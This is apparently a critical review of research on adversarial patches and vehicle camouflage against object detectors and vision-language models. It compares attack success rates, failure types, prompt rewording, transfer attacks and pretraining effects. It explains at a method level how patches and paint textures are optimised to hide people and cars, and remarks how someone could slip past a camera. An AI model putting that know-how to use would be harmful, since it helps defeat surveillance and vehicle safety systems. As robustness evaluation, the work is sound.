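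Fine-tuning on COCO may have removed an advantage that YOLO26s once had. Attacking YOLO-World before and after the same kind of fine-tuning would be a direct way to check. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned it on COCO, which raised the small model's AP from 37.6 to 45.9, but Liang and colleagues attacked only one of the two versions. Attacking both would have tested the effect of fine-tuning with almost everything else held constant.

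A less flattering explanation is that the attack on YOLO-World was simply weak. Its score for a region is a scaled and shifted cosine similarity,

$$s_{k,j}=\alpha\,\frac{e_k\cdot w_j}{\lVert e_k\rVert\,\lVert w_j\rVert}+\beta,$$

where $e_k$ describes the region, $w_j$ describes the word, and training sets the scale $\alpha$ and the shift $\beta$ (which have nothing to do with the weights in the patch loss). An optimiser with a fixed learning rate may make good progress on one model's scores and stall on another's. Thys and colleagues saw how much this can matter when a different suppression term for the same detector left three times as many people detected. Several random starts and learning rates per model would have been a useful check, and the benchmark has one patch for each.

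The second pair is Grounding DINO and RT-DETRv2, both transformer detectors in the line that began with DETR in 2020. Grounding DINO was trained more broadly and has eight to twelve times as many parameters. Its broader training had no visible benefit at the standard settings, where the figures were 63.6% and 54.9% for Grounding DINO and 61.9% for RT-DETRv2.

This result depends heavily on the threshold, however:

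| Detector | At 0.1 | At its standard threshold | At the strictest threshold tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETRv2 | 34.7% | 61.9% (0.5) | 68.6% (0.7) |
| Grounding DINO-Tiny | 4.5% | 63.6% (0.3) | 81.2% (0.4) |
| Grounding DINO-Base | 3.6% | 54.9% (0.3) | 77.4% (0.4) |

The patch rarely erased Grounding DINO's box around the person. In most cases it lowered the box's score to between 0.1 and 0.3, which was below the operator's threshold. With YOLO11s, lowering the threshold recovered few of the lost people. A single figure at the standard threshold does not show this difference between the models.

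Grounding DINO's result at a threshold of 0.1 does not show that it is safe, because the benchmark counts one good box among many as a success and does not penalise the extra false boxes. A fair comparison would set each detector's threshold to allow the same number of false alarms on unpatched images, then count the people it misses on patched ones.

### Missing boxes and misplaced boxes

Liang and colleagues sort the failures into three types by what the model outputs. In an omission, the model outputs no valid box. In a substitution, the box matches the patch with an IoU of at least 0.5. In a displacement, there is a box, but it matches neither the patch nor the person. A box drawn exactly around the patch cannot count as a detection of the person, because its IoU with the person's box is at most 0.25.

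The table gives each kind of failure as a percentage of the model's gray-control set, so the three figures for a dataset add up to the cASR, apart from rounding.

| Model | Output format | Omission | Substitution | Displacement | Omission, Waymo | Substitution, Waymo | Displacement, Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | Score threshold | 72.8 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 81.5 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| YOLO26s | Score threshold | 62.2 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 31.0 | 0.0 | 7.6 |
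| RT-DETRv2 | Score threshold | 53.5 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 61.2 | 0.5 | 18.7 |
| YOLO-World | Text match | 15.6 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 22.4 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| Grounding DINO-Tiny | Text match | 49.4 | 3.4 | 10.8 | 8.8 | 16.6 | 36.7 |
| Grounding DINO-Base | Text match | 29.9 | 10.7 | 14.3 | 1.4 | 18.0 | 20.9 |
| InternVL3-2B | Opening token | 56.7 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 1.3 | 29.5 |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | Opening token | 53.4 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 8.9 | 0.1 | 6.3 |
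| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | Free text | 0.7 | 0.3 | 8.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Free text | 0.0 | 1.5 | 18.7 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 38.8 |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | Free text | 0.0 | 5.2 | 9.1 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 4.7 |

On the test photographs, whether an attack removes a box or misplaces it depends largely on the model's output format. A detector drops a box when its score falls below the threshold, so an attack that lowers the score removes boxes. InternVL3 and PaliGemma 2 begin each box with a dedicated token. If the patch makes that token unlikely, the model writes something else and never gives the coordinates. The three free-text VLMs write coordinates as ordinary text, and no single token determines whether the box appears, so an attack can change the coordinates but the model still writes all four.

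This explains the low rates of the free-text models at least as well as robustness does. An attack succeeds if it removes a box. If it can only disturb the coordinates, it has to move the box far enough to bring the IoU below 0.5, and the optimiser's objective did not include moving the box. The paper's formula for all five VLMs lowers the probability of a box-opening token, but three of them have no token that decides whether a box appears, so their patches were optimised for a goal they could not reach.

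Other objectives would suit these models better. *Adversarial Robustness for Visual Grounding of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2024) reports successful attacks on the coordinates themselves. One makes the model draw a wrong box for each object, another forces every answer to the same chosen box, and a third swaps the boxes of different objects in one image. On tasks without boxes, *InfraPatch* (2026) describes grayscale patches that pushed ten VLM variants adapted to infrared images towards an answer the attacker chose. Success rates ranged from 86% to 100%, counting only images that the model had answered correctly before the attack. Neither result gives a cASR for Qwen3-VL or MiniCPM-V, but both make it risky to read 20% or 9% as the most a patch can do.

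The benchmark also gives free-text models credit for guessing. Every image contains one person, and MiniCPM-V's prompt asks for a box and "nothing else", which all but rules out an answer that nobody is there. When the person fills most of the frame, a box around the middle can reach an IoU of 0.5 even if the model no longer detects the person. A detector can't score this way, because it outputs no box when its confidence falls below the threshold. Adding images without people would have revealed any model that draws a box whether or not someone is there.

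Output format depends partly on training, so an experimenter could vary it within one model family. *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* (2025) describes Rex-Omni, a model built on Qwen2.5-VL-3B that places an opening token before its coordinates. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes another format, which puts a count before each object's name and uses zero for anything absent from the image. Attacking closely related models with different formats would separate the effect of format from the other differences between InternVL3 and Qwen3-VL. The current evidence for that effect comes from two VLMs with an opening token and three without.

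Liang and colleagues consider misplaced boxes more dangerous than missing ones, because a downstream system can detect an empty output but can't detect that a box is wrong. This is true for a robot that already knows a person is present, such as one following its owner, but not for a security camera or a car, where an empty output is also normal for an empty scene. Someone trying to pass a camera unnoticed needs the model to miss them entirely, since a misplaced box might still raise the alarm.

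Displacement also includes boxes that are on the person but cover only part of them. A box around someone's head and chest but not their legs might have an IoU of 0.45 and so count as displaced, even though a car that reacted to the box would still brake for the person.

### A stricter test of the box

The free-text models look worse when the test requires a more accurate box. When the researchers raised the required IoU from 0.5 to 0.9, Qwen3-VL's cASR rose from 20.1% to 95.6%, the highest of any model on these photographs. InternVL3's rose only from 57.7% to 62.8%, and PaliGemma 2's from 55.2% to 68.6%.

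The geometry accounts for the difference. A box 100 pixels wide can slide 33 pixels sideways before its IoU falls below 0.5, but only about 5 before it falls below 0.9. Qwen3-VL had no omissions at any threshold, so all of the increase comes from boxes it drew less accurately. Most of InternVL3's failures were missing boxes, which fail at both 0.5 and 0.9.

How much of Qwen3-VL's rise is due to the patch depends on how the researchers selected the control images. The definition of cASR uses the same IoU threshold for the gray square and the optimised patch. If they reselected the images at 0.9, nearly every box that met that threshold under the gray square fell below it under the patch. If they kept the images selected at 0.5, the 95.6% also includes boxes that were never accurate to 0.9. In the first case, the patch makes Qwen3-VL's boxes less accurate in almost all the selected images,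 an effect that the usual threshold misses. That hardly matters for deciding whether a person is present, but it could matter a great deal for a robot that reaches for an object or estimates distance from the height of a box.

### Street images

On the Waymo images, the VLMs compare better with the closed-set detectors than they did on the test photographs. The patches broke 86.1% of cases for YOLO11s and 80.4% for RT-DETRv2, but no more than 40% for any VLM. However, the rate for YOLO26s, a closed-set detector as small as YOLO11s, was only 38.7%, slightly below Qwen3-VL's. The measured advantage of some VLMs would therefore be large in a study whose only small detector was YOLO11s, but small if that detector were YOLO26s.

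Differences in resolution may account for part of the VLMs' lead. Images were resized to 448 by 448 pixels for VLMs and 640 by 640 for detectors. A pedestrian who takes up 5% of the image's width is then about 22 pixels wide for a VLM and 32 for a detector, which makes the patch about 11 or 16 pixels across. The patch therefore covers roughly half as many pixels for the VLM, and a 160-pixel design loses most of its detail at either size. Optimising new patches on small, distant pedestrians would show whether the VLMs resist the attack or whether these patches became too small to work.

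The control sets are another problem. Without any patch, InternVL3 found only 27.6% of the Waymo pedestrians and MiniCPM-V 51.1%. Their rates are based on 305 and 366 of the 999 images, presumably the easier ones. InternVL3 also found more people with a gray square on the chest (305) than without one (about 276). The square seems to have helped in at least 29 images, perhaps by drawing attention to the spot, so the gray control was not neutral for this model.

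The kind of failure changed along with the rate. InternVL3's omissions fell from 56.7% to 4.6% while its displacements rose from 1.0% to 29.5%, and both versions of Grounding DINO also shifted from omissions toward displacements. The closed-set detectors and YOLO-World still failed mostly by omission. Output format therefore does not determine the kind of failure once the images change, even for a model with an opening token.

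Some of the new displacements may be ordinary false alarms. A result counts as an omission only if the model reports no box anywhere in the image, so if a detector misses the pedestrian but mistakes a signpost for a person, the result counts as a displacement. Street scenes contain more such objects than portraits do. Counting the stray boxes on unpatched Waymo images would show how often this happened. Such false alarms can't explain the substitutions, which rose from 3.4% to 16.6% for Grounding DINO-Tiny, because those boxes fit the patch.

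### Rewording the prompt

A VLM's result also depends on the words of the request. Liang and colleagues kept each patch as it was and tried three new prompts per model, with these results:

| Model | cASR with the original prompt | cASR with three rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2-3B | 55.2% | 57.0%, 43.4%, 39.2% |
| InternVL3-2B | 57.7% | 29.0%, 45.9%, 28.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 20.1% | 17.2%, 17.1%, 17.9% |
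| LFM2.5-VL-3B | 14.3% | 1.6%, 2.3%, 1.3% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 9.2% | 19.7%, 42.7%, 30.1% |

For LFM2.5-VL and InternVL3, the patch worked best with the prompt used to optimise it, as one would expect. An operator could weaken such an attack just by rewording the prompt. The attacker can counter this by averaging over many wordings during optimisation, in the same way as over rotations and brightness.

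MiniCPM-V, by contrast, was the most robust of the eleven models with its original prompt, but the same patch made it fail in 42.7% of cases when the request began with "Identify the person" instead of "Locate the person". Omissions also appeared in 7 to 9% of cases when the prompts no longer told the model to output only a box. If the researchers did not select a new control set for each prompt, some of these failures may come from wordings that work badly even without an optimised patch. Either way, MiniCPM-V ranked below YOLO-World with all three rewordings, and a new patch optimised for one of those prompts could cause even more failures.

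## Vehicle camouflage made for one detector and shown to others

Liang and colleagues optimised a separate patch for every model, but researchers who work on vehicle camouflage usually optimise one texture against one detector, then test the painted car on several others. Some of these tests now include large pretrained models, which keep more of their accuracy than the small ones. The attacker never optimised a texture against the large models, so these tests don't show how well they would withstand camouflage made for them.

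### How R-PGA paints a car

*R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses pictures of a car from many sides to rebuild it as a cloud of small, soft-edged 3D blobs. This technique, Gaussian splatting, renders quickly and lets gradients pass from the image back to each blob.

In ordinary Gaussian splatting, a blob's colour includes the light that fell on the car in the original pictures, and it can change with the viewing angle. An optimiser can therefore make one spot on the door a different colour from the left than from the right, which no paint could do. To prevent this, R-PGA stores the paint's colour separately from its shininess and the direction the surface faces, calculates the lighting afresh for each image, and lets the optimiser change only the paint colour.

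At each step, the software picks a camera angle, distance and type of lighting, then renders the car. A second network adjusts the background to match the new light. YOLOv3 processes the combined image, and the loss is its confidence in the box that best overlaps the car. Gradient descent then changes the paint to lower that confidence. Lou and colleagues ran 20,000 steps with eight images each.

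Averaging over all views, the standard approach, can produce a texture that works from most sides and fails from a few. Lou and colleagues found that three earlier methods failed at similar angles. R-PGA keeps a running average $s_i$ of the loss for each combination $c_i$ of angle, distance and lighting, and picks combinations with probability

$$P(c_i)=\frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}},$$

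where $\tau$ was set to 1. If the running loss is 0.9 for a view of the bonnet and 0.2 for a view of the side, the bonnet comes up about twice as often ($e^{0.7}\approx 2.0$).

### Results on eight detectors

The test images came from CARLA, a driving simulator, and covered six kinds of weather, four distances from 5 to 20 m, ten camera heights from level to directly overhead, and 18 directions around the car. That makes 4,320 images for each texture. The table gives AP at an IoU of 0.5 on a 100-point scale, and the last two columns are calculated from the first two.

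| Detector | Clean car | R-PGA car | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (white-box) | 52.51 | 2.27 | 50.24 | 95.7% |
| YOLOX | 73.95 | 3.25 | 70.70 | 95.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 57.12 | 2.23 | 54.89 | 96.1% |
| Mask R-CNN | 62.70 | 5.65 | 57.05 | 91.0% |
| Deformable-DETR | 58.77 | 2.06 | 56.71 | 96.5% |
| PVT | 73.12 | 25.21 | 47.91 | 65.5% |
| DINO | 89.93 | 74.21 | 15.72 | 17.5% |
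| GLIP | 93.87 | 67.49 | 26.38 | 28.1% |

The first six are closed-set detectors trained on COCO. Lou and colleagues call the last two "vision foundation models", a term for large models pretrained on broad data, but only one of them fits that description well.

GLIP (Grounded Language-Image Pre-training) is an open-vocabulary detector. The DINO in this table is a closed-set detection transformer that Liu and colleagues used as a baseline. It differs from Grounding DINO, which added text input to that design, and from a family of image backbones, also named DINO, that learn from unlabelled pictures.

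Lou and colleagues do not state which trained version of either model they used or what data it was trained on. DINO's score can't be zero-shot, because a closed-set detector can only detect cars if it was trained on labelled cars. If that training used COCO, DINO's detection training was no broader than that of the six smaller models. GLIP is the only model in the table known to have learned from images and text together, yet it lost more than DINO by either measure. That would be surprising if image-text pretraining were the main source of resistance.

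The researchers also printed their texture on stickers and covered a 1:24 scale toy car with them. In about 1,200 photographs taken from 20 to 50 cm away, YOLOv3's AP fell from 91.3 on the original car to 28.4 on the covered one. The texture worked best in normal light, where AP was 18.5, and less well in strong light (30.3) and low light (36.4). YOLOv3 was the only detector in this test, so the results for DINO and GLIP come entirely from simulation.

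Neither test included a car with a random, unoptimised pattern, so some of the loss may come from distribution shift. That share is probably small for YOLOv3, whose score fell only from 52.5 to 49.8 points when the simulated car had FCA, an older optimised texture that also covers the whole vehicle.

### What a borrowed texture can measure

In tests by Lou and colleagues, a texture made for YOLOv3 harmed DINO and GLIP less than it harmed the other six models. The texture transferred well to most of the small detectors, including Deformable-DETR, which uses transformer layers, so DINO and GLIP do differ from those detectors in how they respond to it. But the results don't support the paper's broader claim that DINO and GLIP have "greater inherent robustness" than conventional detectors.

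An attacker who wanted to hide a car from GLIP would optimise the paint against GLIP. Both larger models are differentiable, so the attacker could run the same procedure on either one instead of YOLOv3. Lou and colleagues did not try this. If they had made a texture for GLIP and tested it on YOLOv3, YOLOv3 might also have kept most of its accuracy. Few people would then call YOLOv3 more robust. They would more likely conclude that the texture exploited features that GLIP relies on and YOLOv3 does not.

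How well a texture transfers also depends on the texture. PGA, an earlier method from the same group, reduced YOLOv3's AP to 3.18, almost as low as R-PGA did. Yet DINO lost only 6.69 points to PGA, compared with 15.72 to R-PGA, and YOLOX still scored 30.22. An evaluator who had only PGA would have judged both DINO and YOLOX to be much more robust. (The paper's two results tables disagree about the YOLOv3 scores of five other methods, apparently because some column labels were swapped, so the DINO and GLIP scores for those methods are unreliable.)

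Transfer tests therefore tend to overstate the robustness of models whose architecture differs from the one the attack was designed against. A model can do well because it is hard to fool or because it differs from the model the attacker used, and a transfer score alone is not enough to tell which. Large pretrained models usually differ from YOLOv3 in design, training data, image resolution and output format, so they benefit from this mismatch more than another small detector would.

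### Direct attacks on large detection transformers

*Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, ICCV 2025) reports both direct attacks and attacks borrowed from other models on the same kinds of model. It covers twelve transformer detectors with 40 million to just over 1 billion parameters. The attack, AFOG, is digital and adds faint noise to the entire image. It takes ten steps along the gradients of the model under test and learns during those steps which parts of the image should get the most noise.

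AFOG was compared with five older attacks built on Faster R-CNN or similar convolutional detectors. A detector with a large Swin transformer backbone had a mean AP of 56.8 without an attack. The older attacks reduced this to between 42.3 and 50.7, while AFOG reduced it to 7.3, even though it could change each pixel only half as much. DETR, a smaller transformer detector, scored 42.1 without an attack, 12.7 to 28.6 under the older attacks, and 4.1 under AFOG.

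These gaps are only approximate because Yahn and colleagues copied the older results from other papers without the clean scores from those experiments. Direct access also doesn't guarantee success. A direct attack called DBA, which mostly alters the background, left the Swin detector at 56.7, and three direct attacks on DETR left it between 21.0 and 34.9. The best borrowed attack did better than all three. GARSDC, which the paper classes as a borrowed attack, reduced DETR to 6.0 but needed more than 3,000 steps.

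The direct attacks do show that model size offers little protection. The table gives mean AP for six of the twelve models. Plain AFOG pushes boxes and class labels away from the model's original predictions, while a variant, AFOG-V, tries to remove every detection.

| Detector | Parameters | Clean | AFOG | AFOG-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 backbone | 39.8 million | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
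| AlignDETR | 47.6 million | 51.4 | 18.1 | 1.6 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 backbone | 47.6 million | 49.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| DINO, Swin-L backbone | 217.2 million | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 |
| DETA | 218.8 million | 62.9 | 25.6 | 3.7 |
| DINO, EVA backbone | 1.04 billion | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 |

The detector built on EVA, a backbone with broad pretraining, is about 26 times the size of DETR. Under plain AFOG, the EVA detector keeps 20% of its clean score and DETR keeps 10%, but under AFOG-V, the EVA detector keeps 7% and DETR keeps 11%. AlignDETR looks more than three times as robust as the DINO model of the same size under one objective, and about equally robust under the other.

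Seven of the twelve models use the DINO detection design, and AFOG-V reduced all seven to 4.1 or less. DINO's design is therefore probably not the reason it kept 74 points against R-PGA. But these results can't predict how well a texture optimised against DINO would work, because AFOG computes new noise for each image and can change every pixel, whereas someone painting a car controls only its surface and needs a pattern that works from every side.

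### Forty-eight detectors in one simulator

Transfer can also distort a comparison among closed-set detectors. In *PADetBench*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) applied the finished patterns from 23 published physical attacks to simulated cars, pedestrians and traffic signs in CARLA. They tested 48 detectors, none of them open-vocabulary. The simulator let them use identical weather, camera positions and sunlight for every pattern. The main comparison used 7,200 images per attack.

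Their attack success rate is a relative loss of recall, the share of real objects that a detector finds:

$$\mathrm{ASR}=1-\frac{\text{recall with the attack}}{\text{recall without it}}.$$

A detector whose recall falls from 90% to 45% has an ASR of 50%.

The attacks reduced detectors' average recall by up to half for vehicles, but by less than 20% for pedestrians. Lian and colleagues suggest this is because designers of vehicle textures usually take three-dimensional shape into account, while many patterns for people are flat patches that work only from some angles. Attack success rates on vehicles ranged from below 20% for some textures to above 70% for one called ACTIVE. Some of the patterns in the benchmark were designed for other tasks, either fooling aerial detectors or fooling networks that estimate distance.

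The detectors that held up best included EfficientNet, RTMDet, several YOLO models from YOLOv5 to YOLOv8, and DDQ, a transformer. Detectors that were more accurate on ordinary images were not consistently more robust. Lian and colleagues attribute the good results of newer detectors partly to attack methods lagging behind detection methods, since the attacks' designers had worked with older models.

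Liang and colleagues' benchmark of eleven models supports this explanation. When each model faced a patch made for it, two newer YOLO models, YOLO11s and YOLO26s, were the most vulnerable. The two benchmarks used different objects and YOLO versions, so they don't contradict each other. But anyone who saw only the simulated results might recommend a small YOLO model for its robustness, just as a reader of the R-PGA results might recommend DINO. In both cases, the model may have done well mainly because the attacker had optimised the pattern for a different detector.

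### A camouflage that fooled VLMs without targeting them

Camouflage made for one detector can also be strong against others. In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an image generator to repaint vehicles in photographs. The new paint imitates either the vehicle's immediate surroundings or something typical of the scene, such as grass, water or sky. An additional loss term trains the generator to lower the confidence of one chosen detector, either Faster R-CNN or ViTDet, which has a transformer backbone.

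The researchers tested no open-vocabulary detectors, but they asked a VLM whether each picture contained a vehicle. The table gives the results on COCO photographs, averaged over the two paint styles. Detector figures are AP at an IoU of 0.5, and the VLM's figure is the percentage of correct answers.

| Model tested | Original photographs | Repainted to fool Faster R-CNN | Repainted to fool ViTDet |
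|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 85.6 | not a transfer test | 38.5 |
| ViTDet | 91.4 | 40.0 | not a transfer test |
| YOLOv5 | 88.3 | 30.2 | 34.4 |
| YOLOv8 | 90.7 | 39.0 | 39.6 |
| VLM | 87.5 | 31.8 | 33.0 |

The VLM lost about as much accuracy as the small detectors, although nobody had optimised the paint against it. On aerial photographs its accuracy fell even further, from 96.3% to about 11%. Fang and colleagues cite two VLMs, moondream2 and InternVL3, without stating which one gave these answers.

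Some of this loss occurs without optimisation against a detector, because a boat painted like water is harder to see. When the researchers removed the term that targets the detector and only restyled the vehicles, Faster R-CNN's AP still fell from 85.6 to between 65 and 67, and ViTDet's from 91.4 to between 72 and 74. Fang and colleagues report no such control for the VLM, so ordinary camouflage could explain much of its failure or only a little.

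The generator also has more freedom than R-PGA because it edits each photograph separately, while R-PGA has to find one coat of paint that works from every side. In a small physical test, the researchers projected the edited images onto 3D-printed models and photographed the result. Faster R-CNN missed all 15 vehicles, but only at unusually strict confidence thresholds of 0.948 for the aerial scenes and 0.806 for the others. Some of the vehicles scored as high as about 0.7, so the detector would probably have reported them at the common threshold of 0.5.

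### Points lost and shares lost

Two models tested with the same pattern and images can rank differently in robustness depending on whether the researcher measures the absolute or relative drop in AP. The absolute drop is the clean AP minus the attacked AP, and the relative drop is that difference divided by the clean AP.

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) studies clothing patterns that resemble military splinter camouflage. Its method scatters 256 points over a square and gives each one a colour from a fixed palette. Every pixel takes the colour of the nearest point, which divides the square into angular patches. The optimiser can move the points but can't change their colours. The researchers used software to put the patterns on the clothes of computer-generated people, and printed none of them.

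Unlike R-PGA, the study used a random pattern in the same colours as a control. With a dark palette, YOLOv10b scored 70 AP on people wearing the random pattern and 26 on people wearing the optimised one. With the other four palettes, the optimised pattern lowered the score by 32 to 36 points. The random patterns are effectively ordinary camouflage, so most of the drop comes from the optimised arrangement of the shapes. The colours also matter, because the optimised patterns lost most of their advantage over a random one when the researchers recoloured the finished designs with a different palette.

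The researchers then tested the patterns, all made for YOLOv10b, on other models from the YOLOv9 to YOLOv12 families. These models lost 37 points on average. YOLOv9e lost the least (18 points), followed by YOLOv12n (27), while YOLOv10s and YOLOv9s lost the most (51 and 50). Size did not determine the order, since the two models that lost the least were the largest in the YOLOv9 family and the smallest in the YOLOv12 family.

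Some small models lost fewer points than larger ones, which surprised the researchers. Their explanation is that the smallest model in a family scored about 20 points lower than the largest before the attack, so it had less to lose. The study doesn't list the starting score of each model, but invented numbers with the same 20-point gap show how this works:

| Model | Random pattern | Optimised pattern | Points lost | Share lost |
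|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 90 | 55 | 35 | 39% |
| Small | 70 | 38 | 32 | 46% |

The small model's score drops less in absolute terms but more in relative terms. Its final score, which matters most to someone choosing a detector, is also lower. A low starting score could explain why YOLOv12n lost so little, but not why YOLOv9e also lost little. YOLOv10s may have lost more because it shares its design with the model the patterns were made for.

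The R-PGA results contain real examples of the same problem. Mask R-CNN lost two points more than Faster R-CNN but a smaller share of its clean score. YOLOX lost 20 points more than YOLOv3, yet both lost about 96% of their clean scores. YOLOv3's clean score was 52.51, so it could not have lost as many points as YOLOX did. DINO and GLIP lost the least in both points and share.

Relative drops can make a small loss look large when the detector is poor. A detector that falls from 10 to 5 loses half its score, though the fall may involve only a few objects. Like cASR, a relative drop also measures a weak model only on its easier images. The best comparison would count failures on images that both models get right under the same control pattern, and also report the clean and attacked scores.

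Both kinds of drop are also limited by AP, which depends on how a detector ranks its boxes, not on their confidence values. Suppose a model gives every clean car a score of 0.9 and every false box less than 0.2. If a texture lowers all the cars to 0.3, they still rank above the false boxes and AP doesn't change, but at a threshold of 0.5 the model no longer detects any cars. DINO and GLIP may also have lost confidence in a way that their 74 and 67 points don't reflect, as Liang and colleagues found with Grounding DINO. Lou and colleagues don't give results at a fixed threshold, which would show such a loss.

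## The same attack on models that differ in pretraining

DINO and GLIP withstood paint made for YOLOv3, but they differ from the smaller detectors in design and size as well as in training. Testing whether pretraining itself helps would require changing only the pretraining. Three studies approach this in different ways. None fully achieves it, but a few of the models they tested allow close comparisons.

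### Faint noise on ordinary and vision-language detectors

Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, ran five open-source attacks on detectors with and without pretraining on images and text. They posted the first version in August 2024, and the current figures are from the 17 April 2025 revision.

All five attacks were digital. DPatch and DPAttack put visible patches into the image. TOG, CAT and EBAD added faint noise to the whole image, changing no colour value by more than 10 out of 255. Each attack had ten queries, each a chance to read a detector's output and adjust the image.

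The study tested all five attacks on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3. The strongest version of TOG cut their AP by 55.6% and 60.2%, respectively. DPatch cut it by only 6.4% and 4.0%, but these figures are a poor measure of what patches can do because DPatch normally needs at least 1,000 steps. The study tested only EBAD on GLIP and Grounding DINO, the detectors with image-text pretraining, so it has no patch results for either.

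EBAD optimises its noise on one or more surrogate models, which the attacker has copies of. The noise is meant to make a detector mislabel objects rather than miss them. In a first comparison on 500 COCO photographs, Nguyen and colleagues used each of seven detectors as both surrogate and target. The table shows the share of AP that each target lost.

| Target | Noise made on the target itself | Noise made on the other six, average |
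|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, MobileNet backbone | 43.38% | 4.41% |
| RetinaNet | 27.40% | 11.10% |
| YOLOv3, Darknet backbone | 22.83% | 5.10% |
| FCOS | 18.27% | 6.62% |
| Faster R-CNN | 17.44% | 9.96% |
| GLIP, Swin-T backbone | 14.85% | 4.58% |
| DETR | 8.01% | 7.85% |

The YOLOv3 with the small MobileNet backbone was the easiest model to attack directly, but the hardest to attack with noise made for other models. An evaluator who saw only the results for transferred noise would rank it as robust as GLIP.

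GLIP also did well against noise made on itself. DETR, which had no language pretraining, did better, but this seems to be because the attack failed. Noise optimised on DETR hurt it less than noise optimised on RetinaNet (8.01% against 8.81%), so EBAD gained nothing from direct access to DETR. Yahn and colleagues' attack, also with ten steps, removed about nine tenths of DETR's AP. GLIP's 14.85% may be just as far below the most damage an attacker could do.

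The second comparison used all 5,000 COCO validation photographs and more than 20 detectors. Nguyen and colleagues made three sets of attacked images with different surrogates, plus a set with random noise under the same limit. The table again shows the share of AP lost, for a selection of the detectors.

| Detector and backbone | Random noise | Surrogates: Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3 | Surrogates: those two, FCOS, SSD | Surrogates: YOLOv3, GLIP Swin-T |
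|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 5.54% | 16.61% | 25.47% | 12.50% |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 5.32% | 15.14% | 23.29% | 12.15% |
| RTMDet-L | 3.78% | 7.41% | 9.88% | 6.98% |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 2.41% | 7.03% | 9.45% | 5.93% |
| GLIP, Swin-T | 3.26% | 7.07% | 10.47% | 12.93% |
| GLIP, Swin-L | 1.94% | 4.26% | 6.33% | 4.78% |
| Grounding DINO, Swin-T | 2.91% | 5.82% | 9.14% | 7.95% |
| Grounding DINO, Swin-B | 2.45% | 4.12% | 6.06% | 4.90% |

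Nguyen and colleagues observe that recent detectors lost less than older ones, and suggest new architectures and larger training sets as the reason. Their statement that RTMDet, GLIP and Grounding DINO all lost less than 10% is true only of the first set of attacked images. With four surrogates, the smallest RTMDet lost 12.3% and one version of GLIP lost 13.6%.

These results can be explained without language pretraining. RTMDet-L and the MobileNet YOLOv3, both closed-set detectors, did about as well as GLIP with the Swin-T backbone in the first two sets. GLIP also lost 3.26% under random noise alone, nearly half of what it lost in the first set.

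The last column shows that much of the lead GLIP with Swin-T had over DETR and Faster R-CNN came from the choice of surrogates. In the first set, those two lost more than twice as much as this GLIP. Once the attacker had a copy of it, the model lost slightly more than either of them. The larger GLIP and Grounding DINO still lost less than 5%, but the attacker had no copy of those.

Nguyen and colleagues report that every detector had trained on COCO. This is one strength of the study, because the models shared their final task, but it also means the results are not zero-shot.

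Nearly all the detectors were weaker on small objects. In the first set, Grounding DINO with the Swin-B backbone lost 11.9% on objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels and 1.5% on those larger than 96 by 96. A detector's apparent robustness therefore depends partly on how close the camera was to the object.

### Fabric-like patches on four Vision Transformers

Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, compared four Vision Transformers (ViTs) with the same standard size and basic architecture but different pretraining. A ViT cuts an image into small squares, here 16 pixels wide, and processes them with transformer layers. The researchers fine-tuned the four models as classifiers, not detectors, to decide whether a picture shows a person.

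The training data were 20,000 pictures cropped from COCO, half of them showing people. Cools and colleagues froze the first eight of the twelve layers, so each backbone kept most of what it had learned in pretraining.

The patches came from an adapted version of DAP, a method designed for person detectors. One term in the loss keeps the patch close to a chosen natural image, so that it could pass for printed fabric. At each step, the software also bends the pattern smoothly, as a fold in cloth would, and varies its rotation, size and brightness. For the test, the researchers pasted the patches into the images digitally, without printing any, at random positions and scaled to between 30 and 60% of the image's size.

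Cools and colleagues present their result as a transfer from convolutional networks to ViTs, and mention patches made on YOLOv5. But they also describe optimisation specific to each model, with between 3,024 and 5,328 steps for the four ViTs. They probably took only the method from convolutional networks and optimised each patch on the ViT it attacked. If so, the results are white-box and comparable, but they don't show whether a patch made on a convolutional network would fool a ViT.

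The pretraining is also different from what the paper describes. Hugging Face's *Vision Transformer (base-sized model)*, documentation on a site where developers share models, covers one of the two Google backbones. It learned from the 14 million labelled images of ImageNet-21k and then from the 1 million of ImageNet-1k. Hugging Face lists the same 14 million for the other Google backbone, without the second step. For DINOv3, Hugging Face gives 1,689 million web images. AlphaNeural, another host, adds that the smaller DINOv3 models learned by imitating one with 7 billion parameters. (DINO here means the image backbones, not the detector.)

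| Backbone | Pretraining images | Pretraining method | ASR | Patch optimisation steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google ViT, ImageNet-21k only | 14 million | Labelled images | 40.04% | 3,024 |
| DINOv3 | 1,689 million | Unlabelled images, imitating a larger model | 65.17% | 5,328 |
| Google ViT, with ImageNet-1k step | 14 million, then 1 million | Labelled images, in two stages | 66.40% | 4,015 |
| DINO | 1 million | Unlabelled images | 99.97% | 3,039 |

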